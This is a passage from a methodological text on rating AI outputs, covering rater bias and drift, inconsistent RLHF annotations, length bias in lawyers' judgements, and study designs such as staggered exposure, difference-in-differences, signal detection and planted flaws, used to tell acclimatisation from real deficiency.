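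Differences in how harshly listeners rate also make averages less certain. The usual formula for a margin of error assumes that ratings are independent, but if one harsh listener supplied fifty of them, all fifty will tend to be low. Camp and colleagues found that scores in their repeated MOS tests differed 2.8 times as much as the usual formula predicted. When they instead calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole listeners, the prediction was almost exactly right.

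The model still can't remove a bias that all the raters share. If everyone rates an unfamiliar kind of output 1 point too low, an output with a quality of 2 gets the same scores as one with a quality of 1 that was rated without bias, and the model estimates a quality of 1 for both. If newcomers take off 1 point and experienced raters take off 0.4, a more elaborate model can detect the difference of 0.6, but not the 0.4 that both groups take off.

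A tendency shared by a whole group of raters can be detected only if the scale is set from outside the group. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the Rasch model separately to human and AI raters, so it measures each rater's severity only relative to others of the same kind. Sachdeva and Boudol instead fixed each comment's hatefulness score at a value derived from human ratings, then measured each language model on that scale. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for marking a comment as hateful (a correlation of 0.52). This comparison shows how the models differ from people, but not which of them is right.

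### Rater drift

A rater's severity can change during a day or over several months, which researchers call rater drift. Raters get tired, forget the training or become bored with an error that used to annoy them. A whole team might drift together, for example after weeks of reading distressing material, and comparing its members with each other would not reveal the change.

Repeated reference items can reveal drift, but acclimatisation complicates the check. Suppose a rater's average for a set of familiar reference items falls from 3.8 to 3.6 over a month, while the average for a set of strange ones rises from 3.1 to 3.3. The rater has become 0.2 harsher on familiar work, but now rates strange work 0.4 higher relative to familiar work than before. If the organiser had pooled the two sets, the changes would have cancelled out and the rater would have looked stable.

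If the organiser treats every change as an error and tells this rater to go back to 3.1 for the strange items, that would restore the first impression, which may be the less accurate one. The organiser could instead use the familiar items to correct for severity, and leave the change on the strange items alone until there is some evidence about which score was right.

### Raters who contradict themselves

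Repeated items can also show whether a rater has a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such repeats in two public datasets. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same routine answer to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

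Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, mostly because the reply gave people so little to have an opinion about. In another 14, they thought people had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

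These proportions describe only cases chosen for their inconsistency, so they don't mean that more than half of all ratings reflect no preference. A context effect would also explain some of the cases more simply than the absence of a preference. PRISM's participants often saw replies from several models side by side, and a bland greeting could reasonably get a high score next to a garbled reply and a low one next to a charming reply.

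In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But when a person scored two requests with the same meaning, the scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

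The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't just noise that averages out. However, the scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The researchers leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

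A consistency check is a poor way to detect bias against unfamiliar outputs. A rater who always takes a point off strange outputs will pass easily, while one who gives the same output a 2 in January and a 4 in March may fail, even if the score rose because they had learned to read the format. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent while measuring different things.

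### Brief training and long experience

A short course may do little to replace experience with a new kind of output. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) tested three ways of teaching people to recognise AI writing: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and AI texts. Without training, people did no better than chance at telling text by GPT-3, then a leading model, from human writing. With training, accuracy rose to 55% at best, and the improvement was not significant across the study's stories, news articles and recipes.

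Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got a very different result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. Five people who often used AI for their own writing judged whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was AI-generated. Their majority vote was wrong about only one, although they had no special training or feedback.

Comparing the two studies isn't a fair test of training against experience, because later models had a more recognisable style than GPT-3, a vote among five people is more reliable than one person's guess, and nobody randomly assigned the five to become heavy users. Still, it's plausible that months of use taught them patterns that a brief lesson could not.

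Experience with AI output makes blinding less effective. Replacing newcomers with experienced users may therefore mean that raters mark output down less for being unfamiliar but more for being machine-made.

### Rubrics against preferences

Written criteria are meant to keep raters focused on what matters. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality so they could check the lawyers' judgements against the intended order. Each lawyer scored the answers to some tasks with a rubric written by legal experts, and compared answers in pairs for the other tasks.

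In the pairwise comparisons, lawyers chose the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, they scored that answer higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, and scoring took more than twice as long. When the researchers combined all the judgements on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for pairwise comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The gap in correlations looks larger partly because each task had only three quality levels, so swapping two neighbours cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

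The rubrics did poorly partly because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. A different rubric might have done better. The intended order is also an imperfect standard, since GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" answer to the "good" one only 69 times out of 100.

Length is a bigger problem, because the answer intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore generated new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs but only 43.7% of the altered ones.

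Suppose being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. The two percentages then equal 50 + Q + L and 50 + Q − L, where L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. Solving gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The estimate is rough, and some of that 66% may be deserved, because a longer legal answer can cover more of the issues.

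Lawyers may well have learned to associate length with thorough work. If so, a new format that covered the same issues in half the space would be at a disadvantage in their pairwise comparisons. A good rubric could reduce this bias, unless its author had made the same association.

### Who chooses the anchors

All these methods need someone to decide the right score. For a new kind of output, perhaps nobody can do that yet, and the choice of anchors can then bias the training.

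Suppose a developer's anchors for summaries are all paragraphs, because earlier systems produced paragraphs. The anchor for a coherence score of 7 has a clear opening sentence and smooth transitions. A new system then summarises an article as a labelled diagram. Raters who have learned the standard well will give the diagram a low score because it has no transitions, though some of them might have liked it before the training. They will agree with one another, apply the rule consistently and do well on every reference item.

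Measures of accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because researchers usually define accuracy as closeness to experts' scores. If the experts share the old habits, raters who pick up those habits will be measured as more accurate. Experts' preferences can also differ from other people's. In the reanalysis by Wester and colleagues, speech experts' ranking of the systems by similarity to the original speaker matched the overall ranking less closely than any other group's did. If those experts had set the anchor scores, they would have taught ordinary listeners to judge voices as they do.

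Letting the developer choose new anchors creates the opposite risk. A company that is proud of its diagrams could pick ten of them, give them all a 7 and explain why each one is excellent. Ratings of diagrams would rise after the training, and raters who want to keep their jobs would have a further reason to agree with the company. Ratings would also rise if raters got used to diagrams or learned to read them properly, so the rise alone couldn't show that the diagrams were good.

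Developers can reduce both risks by including good and bad examples of both the new and the familiar kind, so that raters don't learn that one format always deserves a high score. People who don't work on the product can select the anchors. Where possible, the agreed scores should rest on something other than taste. A diagram's score, for example, could depend on how many questions about the article readers can answer after looking at it.

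This is much harder for a poem or a voice, where people's reactions are most of what matters. The anchors then partly create the standard raters apply. That can be reasonable, for example when a publisher wants everything in its house style. But the scores then measure how well an output fits that style, so an output unlike it can be expected to score low.

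## Study designs that separate acclimatisation from real deficiency

Even well-trained raters can give an unfamiliar kind of output a low score that they would raise once they got used to it. A simple test is to have people rate the output, use that kind of output for a few weeks, and then rate it again. A rise in the average from 3.1 to 3.6 may mean that they got used to it, but the second round of ratings also differs from the first in other ways, any of which could have changed the score.

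### Why asking the same people twice is not enough

Practice at rating can raise scores by itself. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes an experiment by Kieran O'Connor and Amar Cheema in which 168 students rated one short story a day, ten in all, over two weeks. The stories came in random order, so the later ones were no better on average, yet the students tended to rate each story higher than the one before. They found rating easier and more enjoyable over time, but did not think they had become more generous. The students were already familiar with short stories, so a similar rise in ratings of an unfamiliar AI format need not mean that people have got used to the format.

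Fatigue or the arrival of a better product can lower the scores, while dropout can raise the average without changing anyone's mind.

The outputs in the two rounds may also differ in quality. In an earlier study, 1,002 people in India judged news headlines before and after playing *Bad News*, an online game that teaches players to spot misinformation. They told true headlines from false ones better afterwards, but they had all judged one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, ran a similar test with 150 people, swapped the two sets for half of them, and found no improvement. Unequal sets could have produced the earlier improvement, but it remains unexplained because even the people who saw the sets in the original order did not improve. Swapping the sets for half the participants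 takes almost no extra effort and removes this possible explanation.

The first rating can influence the second. Someone who gave a format a score of 2 in January may remember the score and repeat it, or may start to look at the format more carefully. Researchers can check for this with a Solomon four-group design, in which some people get the treatment and some don't, and half of each group take a test beforehand. *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults* explains that if the treatment's effect differs between people who took the first test and people who didn't, the test has probably influenced them.

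*The Dual Impact of Pretest Sensitisation* reports an extreme case from a science-teaching programme. Students in the programme finished 1.38 standard deviations above those outside it when both groups had taken a test beforehand, but 0.20 below when neither had. One of the four groups had only nine students, so the figures are very uncertain. Still, a developer who plans to have the same people rate output twice would be wise to include some who rate it only at the end.

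### Randomised prior exposure

A better experiment decides at random who gets used to the new kind of output. For the diagram summaries described earlier, with paragraphs as the familiar kind, the experiment could run like this:

1. The developer randomly splits the recruits into two groups.
2. For four weeks, one group reads diagrams and the other reads paragraphs about the same articles. Nobody scores anything.
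3. In the fifth week, both groups score diagrams and paragraphs that none of them have seen, in a mixed order.

Both groups rate for the first time in the same week, so practice at rating and outside events can't explain a difference between their ratings. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that one group liked diagrams much more than the other at the start.

The comparison group reads paragraphs for the first four weeks so that both groups get practice at reading summaries. If it did nothing, the group that read diagrams would have more practice at reading summaries as well as more experience with diagrams. Seabrooke and colleagues note a similar problem in several studies of *Bad News*, where the comparison group played Tetris, which differs from *Bad News* in many ways besides the training.

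Two groups aren't enough to show how liking changes as people read more diagrams. Since liking can rise and then fall again, several groups who read, say, 0, 5, 20 and 80 diagrams would be better. But more groups would add to an already high cost. With 400 people in each of two groups and two hours of reading a week, the developer pays for 6,400 hours before anyone gives a score. People who are paid to read diagrams may also get used to them differently from people who need the summaries for their work.

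### Newcomers and experienced users in the same week

Companies with a product already in use can stagger the exposure instead. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to do this, developed at Google to learn how the ads people saw on the search page changed their willingness to click on later ones.

Online companies usually compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version (A) and others the new one (B). If the test runs for months, the difference between the groups can change because users learn, but also because of seasonal effects and other updates. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to remove the last two influences with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

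One group of users saw B every day. Each day, the researchers also randomly picked a fresh group from a large pool of people who almost always saw A, and showed them B for that day. Both groups were then using the same version on the same day, and the main difference between them was how long they had been using it. (Strictly, the groups consisted of browser cookies, which only roughly correspond to people.)

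In the notation of Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, the average result in period t for people who began using B in the first period is

α + β_t + τ + δ_t

where α is a starting level, β_t is whatever is special about that period, τ is the immediate effect of B, and δ_t is the change that comes from having used it since the start. For newcomers, the average is α + β_t + τ. Subtracting one from the other gives

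δ_t = experienced users' average − newcomers' average

A holiday, a news story or a rival's launch is part of β_t and drops out.

When Google studied ten changes to its ads system, the results approached new stable levels along roughly exponential curves, with a common learning rate. The company relied on such studies when it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) argue that the method can also measure learning outside advertising. It could plausibly be applied to ratings, though clicks on ads differ greatly from opinions about diagrams.

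Experienced raters have usually had more practice at rating as well as more exposure, so for a fair comparison newcomers need an equal amount of practice on familiar outputs. The groups also mustn't discuss the outputs with each other. Dropout is a particular danger because the experienced group has had weeks to lose its unhappiest members, while the newcomers have just arrived. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* discusses this survivorship bias. Sadeghi and colleagues can count a missing user's clicks as zero, but a developer can't do the same with a missing rating. The developer has to persuade people who quit to give a last score, or give the newcomers paragraphs for four weeks first so that both groups have had the same chance to leave.

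Google's studies typically took about three months each. A rater can be a newcomer only once, so a developer who wants weekly comparisons needs new raters each week. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) points out that switching users in and out of a version can also disorient them.

Google used an alternative that takes fewer resources and needs no newcomers. After running an A/B test for months, the researchers gave both groups the same version and looked for differences that remained. Any such differences had to come from what the groups had used before. However, this method can measure the effect only after the treatment has ended.

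### Difference-in-differences

Sadeghi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, wanted to detect such changes in ordinary A/B tests without recruiting newcomers. They used a standard method called difference-in-differences. If T is the average in the group with the new version and C is the average in the comparison group, then

δ_t = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

The first bracket contains learning plus every other change between the first period and period t. The second contains only those other changes, so subtracting it leaves the learning.

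Suppose one group scores diagrams and its average rises from 3.1 to 3.4 over five weeks. Another group scores paragraphs and its average falls from 3.8 to 3.6, because an impressive rival product has come out. The estimated effect of exposure is (3.4 − 3.1) − (3.6 − 3.8), or 0.5. Without the comparison group, the developer would have estimated it at 0.3.

This works only if outside events affect both groups equally. For example, a newspaper might also mock AI-drawn diagrams in the third week, lowering their ratings by 0.2 but not affecting the paragraphs' ratings. The diagrams' average would then rise only to 3.2, and the estimate would fall to 0.3, even though people had got just as used to the diagrams. A staggered design would still give 0.5, because the newcomers would have read the newspaper too.

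In return, difference-in-differences needs fewer people. Sadeghi and colleagues compare it with a version of the staggered design that splits n people equally into k groups, one of which starts using the new version in each period while one never does. If σ² is the variance of one person's results and ρ is the correlation between the same person's results in two periods, the variance of the estimate is

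- 2kσ²/n for the staggered design
- 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n for difference-in-differences

A staggered design needs six groups for a five-week study. If the correlation between a person's repeated ratings (ρ) is 0.5, its estimate has a variance of 12σ²/n, compared with 4σ²/n for difference-in-differences, so it needs three times as many people for the same precision. In a 14-day simulation by Sadeghi and colleagues, difference-in-differences recovered the speed at which an effect faded almost exactly, while the staggered estimate was too noisy to be useful. But the simulated effect did not vary with outside events, and such variation is the main reason to use a staggered design.

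### The button on msn.com

Sadeghi and colleagues use a Microsoft experiment to show how a good early result can mislead. For some users, the msn.com homepage replaced its usual Outlook.com button with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the page rose by 4.7%, and clicks on the button by 28%. Anyone who took clicks as a sign of approval would have judged the change a success.

The extra clicks on the button fell day after day. The researchers believe people clicked expecting to reach Outlook.com, landed in the wrong program and tried again. Clicks on the neighbouring button also rose by 27%, perhaps because people were checking whether the other buttons still worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying more users.

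The decline was harder to establish for total clicks on the page. The effect was statistically significant on the first day, then lost significance and regained it on the last day. To test for a trend, Sadeghi and colleagues split each user's time in the experiment into two halves and applied the formula. The effect was significantly smaller in the second half (p = 0.0083).

The effect shrank in that test, but the explanation came from people who knew what the button did. Curiosity about a new button would also have produced a decline. In another of the Microsoft experiments, an application showed some users a special page the first time they opened it after an update. Views of the regular page were 5.1% lower than in the comparison group over the first three days, but the difference was small and no longer significant by the third week. The method detected "user-learning" in the first week.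 But both groups saw the regular page whenever they opened the application again, so the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything.

### Solving the gap of 0.7

These designs can finally answer the question about the new kind of output that averaged 3.1 while the familiar kind averaged 3.8. Suppose a developer runs a staggered study and gets these averages in the same week:

| | New kind | Familiar kind | Gap |
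|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Long-exposed raters | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

Exposure accounts for 0.5 points (3.6 − 3.1). The long-exposed raters do not appear to have become more generous in general, because both groups give the familiar kind 3.8. The remaining gap of 0.2 (3.8 − 3.6) is the best estimate of a real deficiency, unless something else explains it, such as raters believing that machines made only the new outputs.

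The remaining gap of 0.2 could also be due to unfinished acclimatisation. If the effect of exposure follows an exponential curve and covers half the remaining distance to its limit every two weeks, four weeks produce three-quarters of the full effect. A rise of 0.5 would then eventually reach 0.67, bringing the new kind to about 3.8, level with the familiar kind. If ratings had already levelled off by the third week, unfinished acclimatisation would not explain the gap. The developer therefore needs ratings from several weeks, though ratings may start to fall later.

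Exposure might also raise the scores of bad work. To find out, the developer can include outputs with a documented fault, such as diagrams that misreport the article. The developer has to choose these before anyone rates them, and for reasons other than dislike. Otherwise the test becomes circular, a risk Meskin and colleagues faced when they looked for more bad paintings.

Suppose newcomers give the known-weak diagrams 2.0 and raters with equal exposure give them 2.3. Exposure has raised the scores of the weak diagrams by 0.3, so only 0.2 of the 0.5-point rise is specific to the new output. That 0.2 is at most evidence that people came to see merits in the new output that the weak diagrams lack.

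Among people who are used to both kinds of output, the gap is 0.2, and that is the gap that matters to a company whose customers will see diagrams every day. Subtracting the other 0.3 from the new output's score would lower it to 3.3 and widen the gap to 0.5. This would be right if exposure had made raters too indulgent towards diagrams but not towards paragraphs. But the weak diagrams were strange to newcomers too. If strangeness had lowered the scores of good and bad diagrams alike by 0.3, the rise only removed an unfair penalty, and the gap is still 0.2. The same is true if years of reading have made raters equally indulgent towards paragraphs.

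Detecting differences this small requires many raters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point and each of the four averages comes from a separate group of 100 people, the estimated specific rise of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.2, so the true rise could easily be zero. With 400 people in each group, the standard error is 0.1.

### Better judgement or lower standards

Philip Higham, a psychologist, began marking essays in Canada, where the average mark was about 70%. After moving to Britain, where 62% was more typical, Higham had to mark the first batch again. Higham's opinion of the essays had not changed, but the standard for each mark had. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) tell this story in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* to show that an average score reflects both how good the work seems to the rater and how readily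 the rater gives high scores.

Signal detection theory separates them. To use it, researchers need some items that they know to be good and some that they know to be flawed. They also have to decide which scores count as approval, such as 4 and 5 on a 5-point scale. If H is the share of good items that a rater approves and F is the share of flawed ones, then sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and the criterion is

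c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%. A rater who approves good and flawed items equally often has a d′ of 0. A rater with a positive c is reluctant to approve items, and one with a negative c approves them readily.

Suppose newcomers approve 55% of good diagrams and 35% of flawed ones. After a month of exposure, they approve 80% of the good ones. To tell whether their judgement has improved, we also need to know how their approval of flawed diagrams has changed.

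| | Good items approved | Flawed items approved | All items approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 55% | 35% | 45% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| After exposure, if raters are more lenient | 80% | 60% | 70% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| After exposure, if raters judge better | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

With equal numbers of good and flawed items, overall approval rises by 25 points if raters become more lenient, but by only 5 if they learn to tell good items from flawed ones. A developer who looked only at overall approval would wrongly treat the larger rise as the better result.

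The rise in d′ from 0.51 to 0.59 could easily be due to chance. If each figure comes from 100 independent judgements of good items and 100 of flawed ones, the standard error of the change is about 0.26. The rise to 1.68 is more than four times its standard error.

People can easily mistake leniency or strictness for skill. After playing the *Bad News* game, players rated false headlines as less reliable. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the studies and found that, in all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of headlines in general, including true ones, without getting better at telling true from false.

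The difference between the average scores of good and flawed items depends partly on how people use the rating scale, so it doesn't reliably measure how well they tell the items apart. Higham and colleagues calculated the effect for true and false headlines rated on a 7-point scale, keeping people's ability to tell them apart constant. The averages would differ by 1.00 if people spread their scores across the scale, and by 2.18 if they gave mostly 1s and 7s.

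Signal detection measures depend much less on how people use the scale, but d′ requires researchers to choose which scores count as approval. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, for example, counted scores of 6 to 10. d′ also assumes that perceived quality follows bell curves of equal width for good and flawed items. Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which uses every point on the scale. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen flawed one, counting ties as half. In their example, it varied by only 0.019 across three ways of using the scale.

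A lower criterion can be a correction. If newcomers reject good and flawed diagrams alike because diagrams look odd, approval of both will rise as the oddness wears off, just as it would if standards had slipped. Ratings of a familiar format, such as paragraphs, help to tell these explanations apart. If approval of flawed paragraphs has risen too, the raters have probably become more lenient about everything. If it hasn't, they may have dropped an unfair penalty on diagrams or become too lenient about them, and researchers need an outside standard to tell which.

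### Planting flaws

Researchers can create items with known flaws by damaging good ones. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in scientific manuscripts to test AI reviewers, and the same method would work with human raters. One error changes a "2.25× speed-up" in the abstract to 2.5× but leaves the correct figure in the results. Another changes the description of a method from performing about as well as earlier ones to beating them all. Because errors like these contradict something elsewhere in the manuscript, a careful reader can catch them without outside knowledge.

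In a test of diagrams, the developer could swap two labels or reverse an arrow, then randomly assign raters to see either the original or the damaged version. Both versions look equally strange, so strangeness can't explain a difference in their scores. If raters with long exposure to diagrams mark the damaged version down more than newcomers do, they have learned to read diagrams, but if they mark it down less, familiarity may have made them careless.

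Even experienced people may remain poor at finding errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to one of two kinds of training or to none, and recorded which errors they caught. A Cochrane review of ten studies on training peer reviewers concludes only that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. So developers can't assume that a month of practice will make raters start noticing flaws.

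The undamaged items may contain flaws that nobody planted, which makes good raters look worse than they are. If raters approve 80% of good items and 20% of flawed ones, but a fifth of the supposedly good items are flawed, they will approve only 68% of the "good" set, and their measured d′ will be 1.31 instead of 1.68.

Planting flaws is easier than running a month of exposure, though experts have to check every item. The main limitation is that planted flaws may not resemble the system's own. A rater who is excellent at spotting swapped labels may still miss that a diagram leaves out the article's most important point. Raters who realise that flaws have been planted may also start looking for swapped labels and neglect everything else.

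### Separate questions and outside outcomes

Asking separately about liking and usefulness can show whether exposure has changed one or both, as in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. But a rater may call a diagram useful for the same reason they like it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations strongly influenced how people evaluated AI answers and could hide factual errors from them. The developer can reduce this overlap by giving the two questions to different people, which doubles the number of raters, or by replacing the question about usefulness with the test suggested earlier, in which readers answer questions about the article. If readers like diagrams more after long exposure but still answer fewer questions correctly than they do with paragraphs, the diagrams have a real deficiency for that purpose.

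The answers to those questions provide an outside outcome, meaning evidence of quality that doesn't come from anyone's opinion of the output. Game results and proof checkers do too. For most commercial products, the nearest equivalent is what users do later, which takes time to observe and isn't always a measure of quality.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities knew about early and late results. Most agreed that novelty effects are common but that an early gain rarely turns into a loss. When Pinterest added badges, for example, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

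The exceptions are more worrying for anyone who rates AI output, because some of them involve content quality. Facebook turned off some of the filters that demoted clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. Those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. YouTube did roughly the opposite by demoting "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.

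Early activity can rise because a product has got worse. When Microsoft deliberately showed less relevant results on its search engine, Bing, people worked harder to refine their searches, then gradually came back less often.

The record of long tests may also be too reassuring, because companies tend to stop tests with large early effects, good or bad, so these rarely appear in it. The experts also warned that early results can be a poor guide when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one, as it often does when it introduces a new kind of AI output. Long tests require someone to maintain two versions for months, while some users go without the better one. Sigerson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

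### Showing that a gap is small

If ratings of diagrams have nearly caught up with ratings of paragraphs, a developer needs an equivalence test to support the claim that diagrams are now as good. The test checks whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. The lack of a significant difference isn't enough, because small studies miss most differences.

The developer first sets a margin. Suppose it would switch to diagrams if their rating were within 0.3 points of the rating for paragraphs. The usual test is then to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and check whether all of it lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

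In the running example the gap is 0.2. If each long-exposed rater scores one output of each kind, and the scores are unrelated and vary by about 1 point, the result depends on the number of raters:

| Raters | 90% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.03 to 0.43 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 400 | 0.08 to 0.32 | Diagrams score lower, perhaps by too much |
| 800 | 0.12 to 0.28 | Diagrams score lower, but by less than the margin |

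With 800 raters, the diagrams are worse than the paragraphs but close enough for the company's purpose. Both can be true because "equivalent" only means that the gap is smaller than the margin. A company could prove almost anything equivalent by choosing a generous margin after seeing the results, so it should commit to a margin beforehand.

Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, can also support a claim of no change. Seabrooke and colleagues got a Bayes factor of 0.10 for a change in players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones, which means the data were about ten times as likely under no change as under their hypothesis of a change. Another of their comparisons gave a factor of 0.97, which favours neither hypothesis. Both results would have been "not significant" in an ordinary significance test.

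### Reading the results

The patterns below assume that raters were randomly assigned to long or short exposure, and that both groups scored the same items in the same week. Some patterns remain ambiguous no matter how many people take part. When ratings fall with exposure, for example, the novelty may have worn off, or people may have noticed that every diagram looks the same. To find out, the developer could show newcomers a large batch of diagrams at once and ask how varied they are.

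| Result | Most likely explanation | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Long-exposed raters score the new kind higher than newcomers do, known-weak items barely rise, and the remaining gap is within the margin | Unfamiliarity | Ratings may fall again with further exposure |
| Approval of good items rises and approval of flawed ones falls | Unfamiliarity, because newcomers could not yet judge the new kind | Raters may have learned to spot only the planted flaws |
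| Ratings of the new kind level off well below the familiar kind, raters catch planted flaws, and people do worse on tasks with it | Real deficiency | The tasks may miss what the new kind does best |
| Part of the gap closes and the rest remains, as in the running example | Unfamiliarity plus a smaller deficiency | Acclimatisation may be unfinished |
| Long-exposed raters score the new kind lower than newcomers do, and the familiar kind the same | Novelty inflation | Long use may have revealed a real flaw, such as repetition |
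| Approval of good and flawed items rises together, for both kinds | Lowered standards | Newcomers may have been too strict |
| Approval of good and flawed items rises together, for the new kind only | No verdict | Raters may have dropped an unfair penalty or become too forgiving |
| Both groups approve good and flawed items about equally often | No verdict | Raters may lack the skill, or the flaws may be too subtle |
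| The interval for the gap includes zero but extends beyond the margin | No verdict | A larger study could show either a difference or equivalence |
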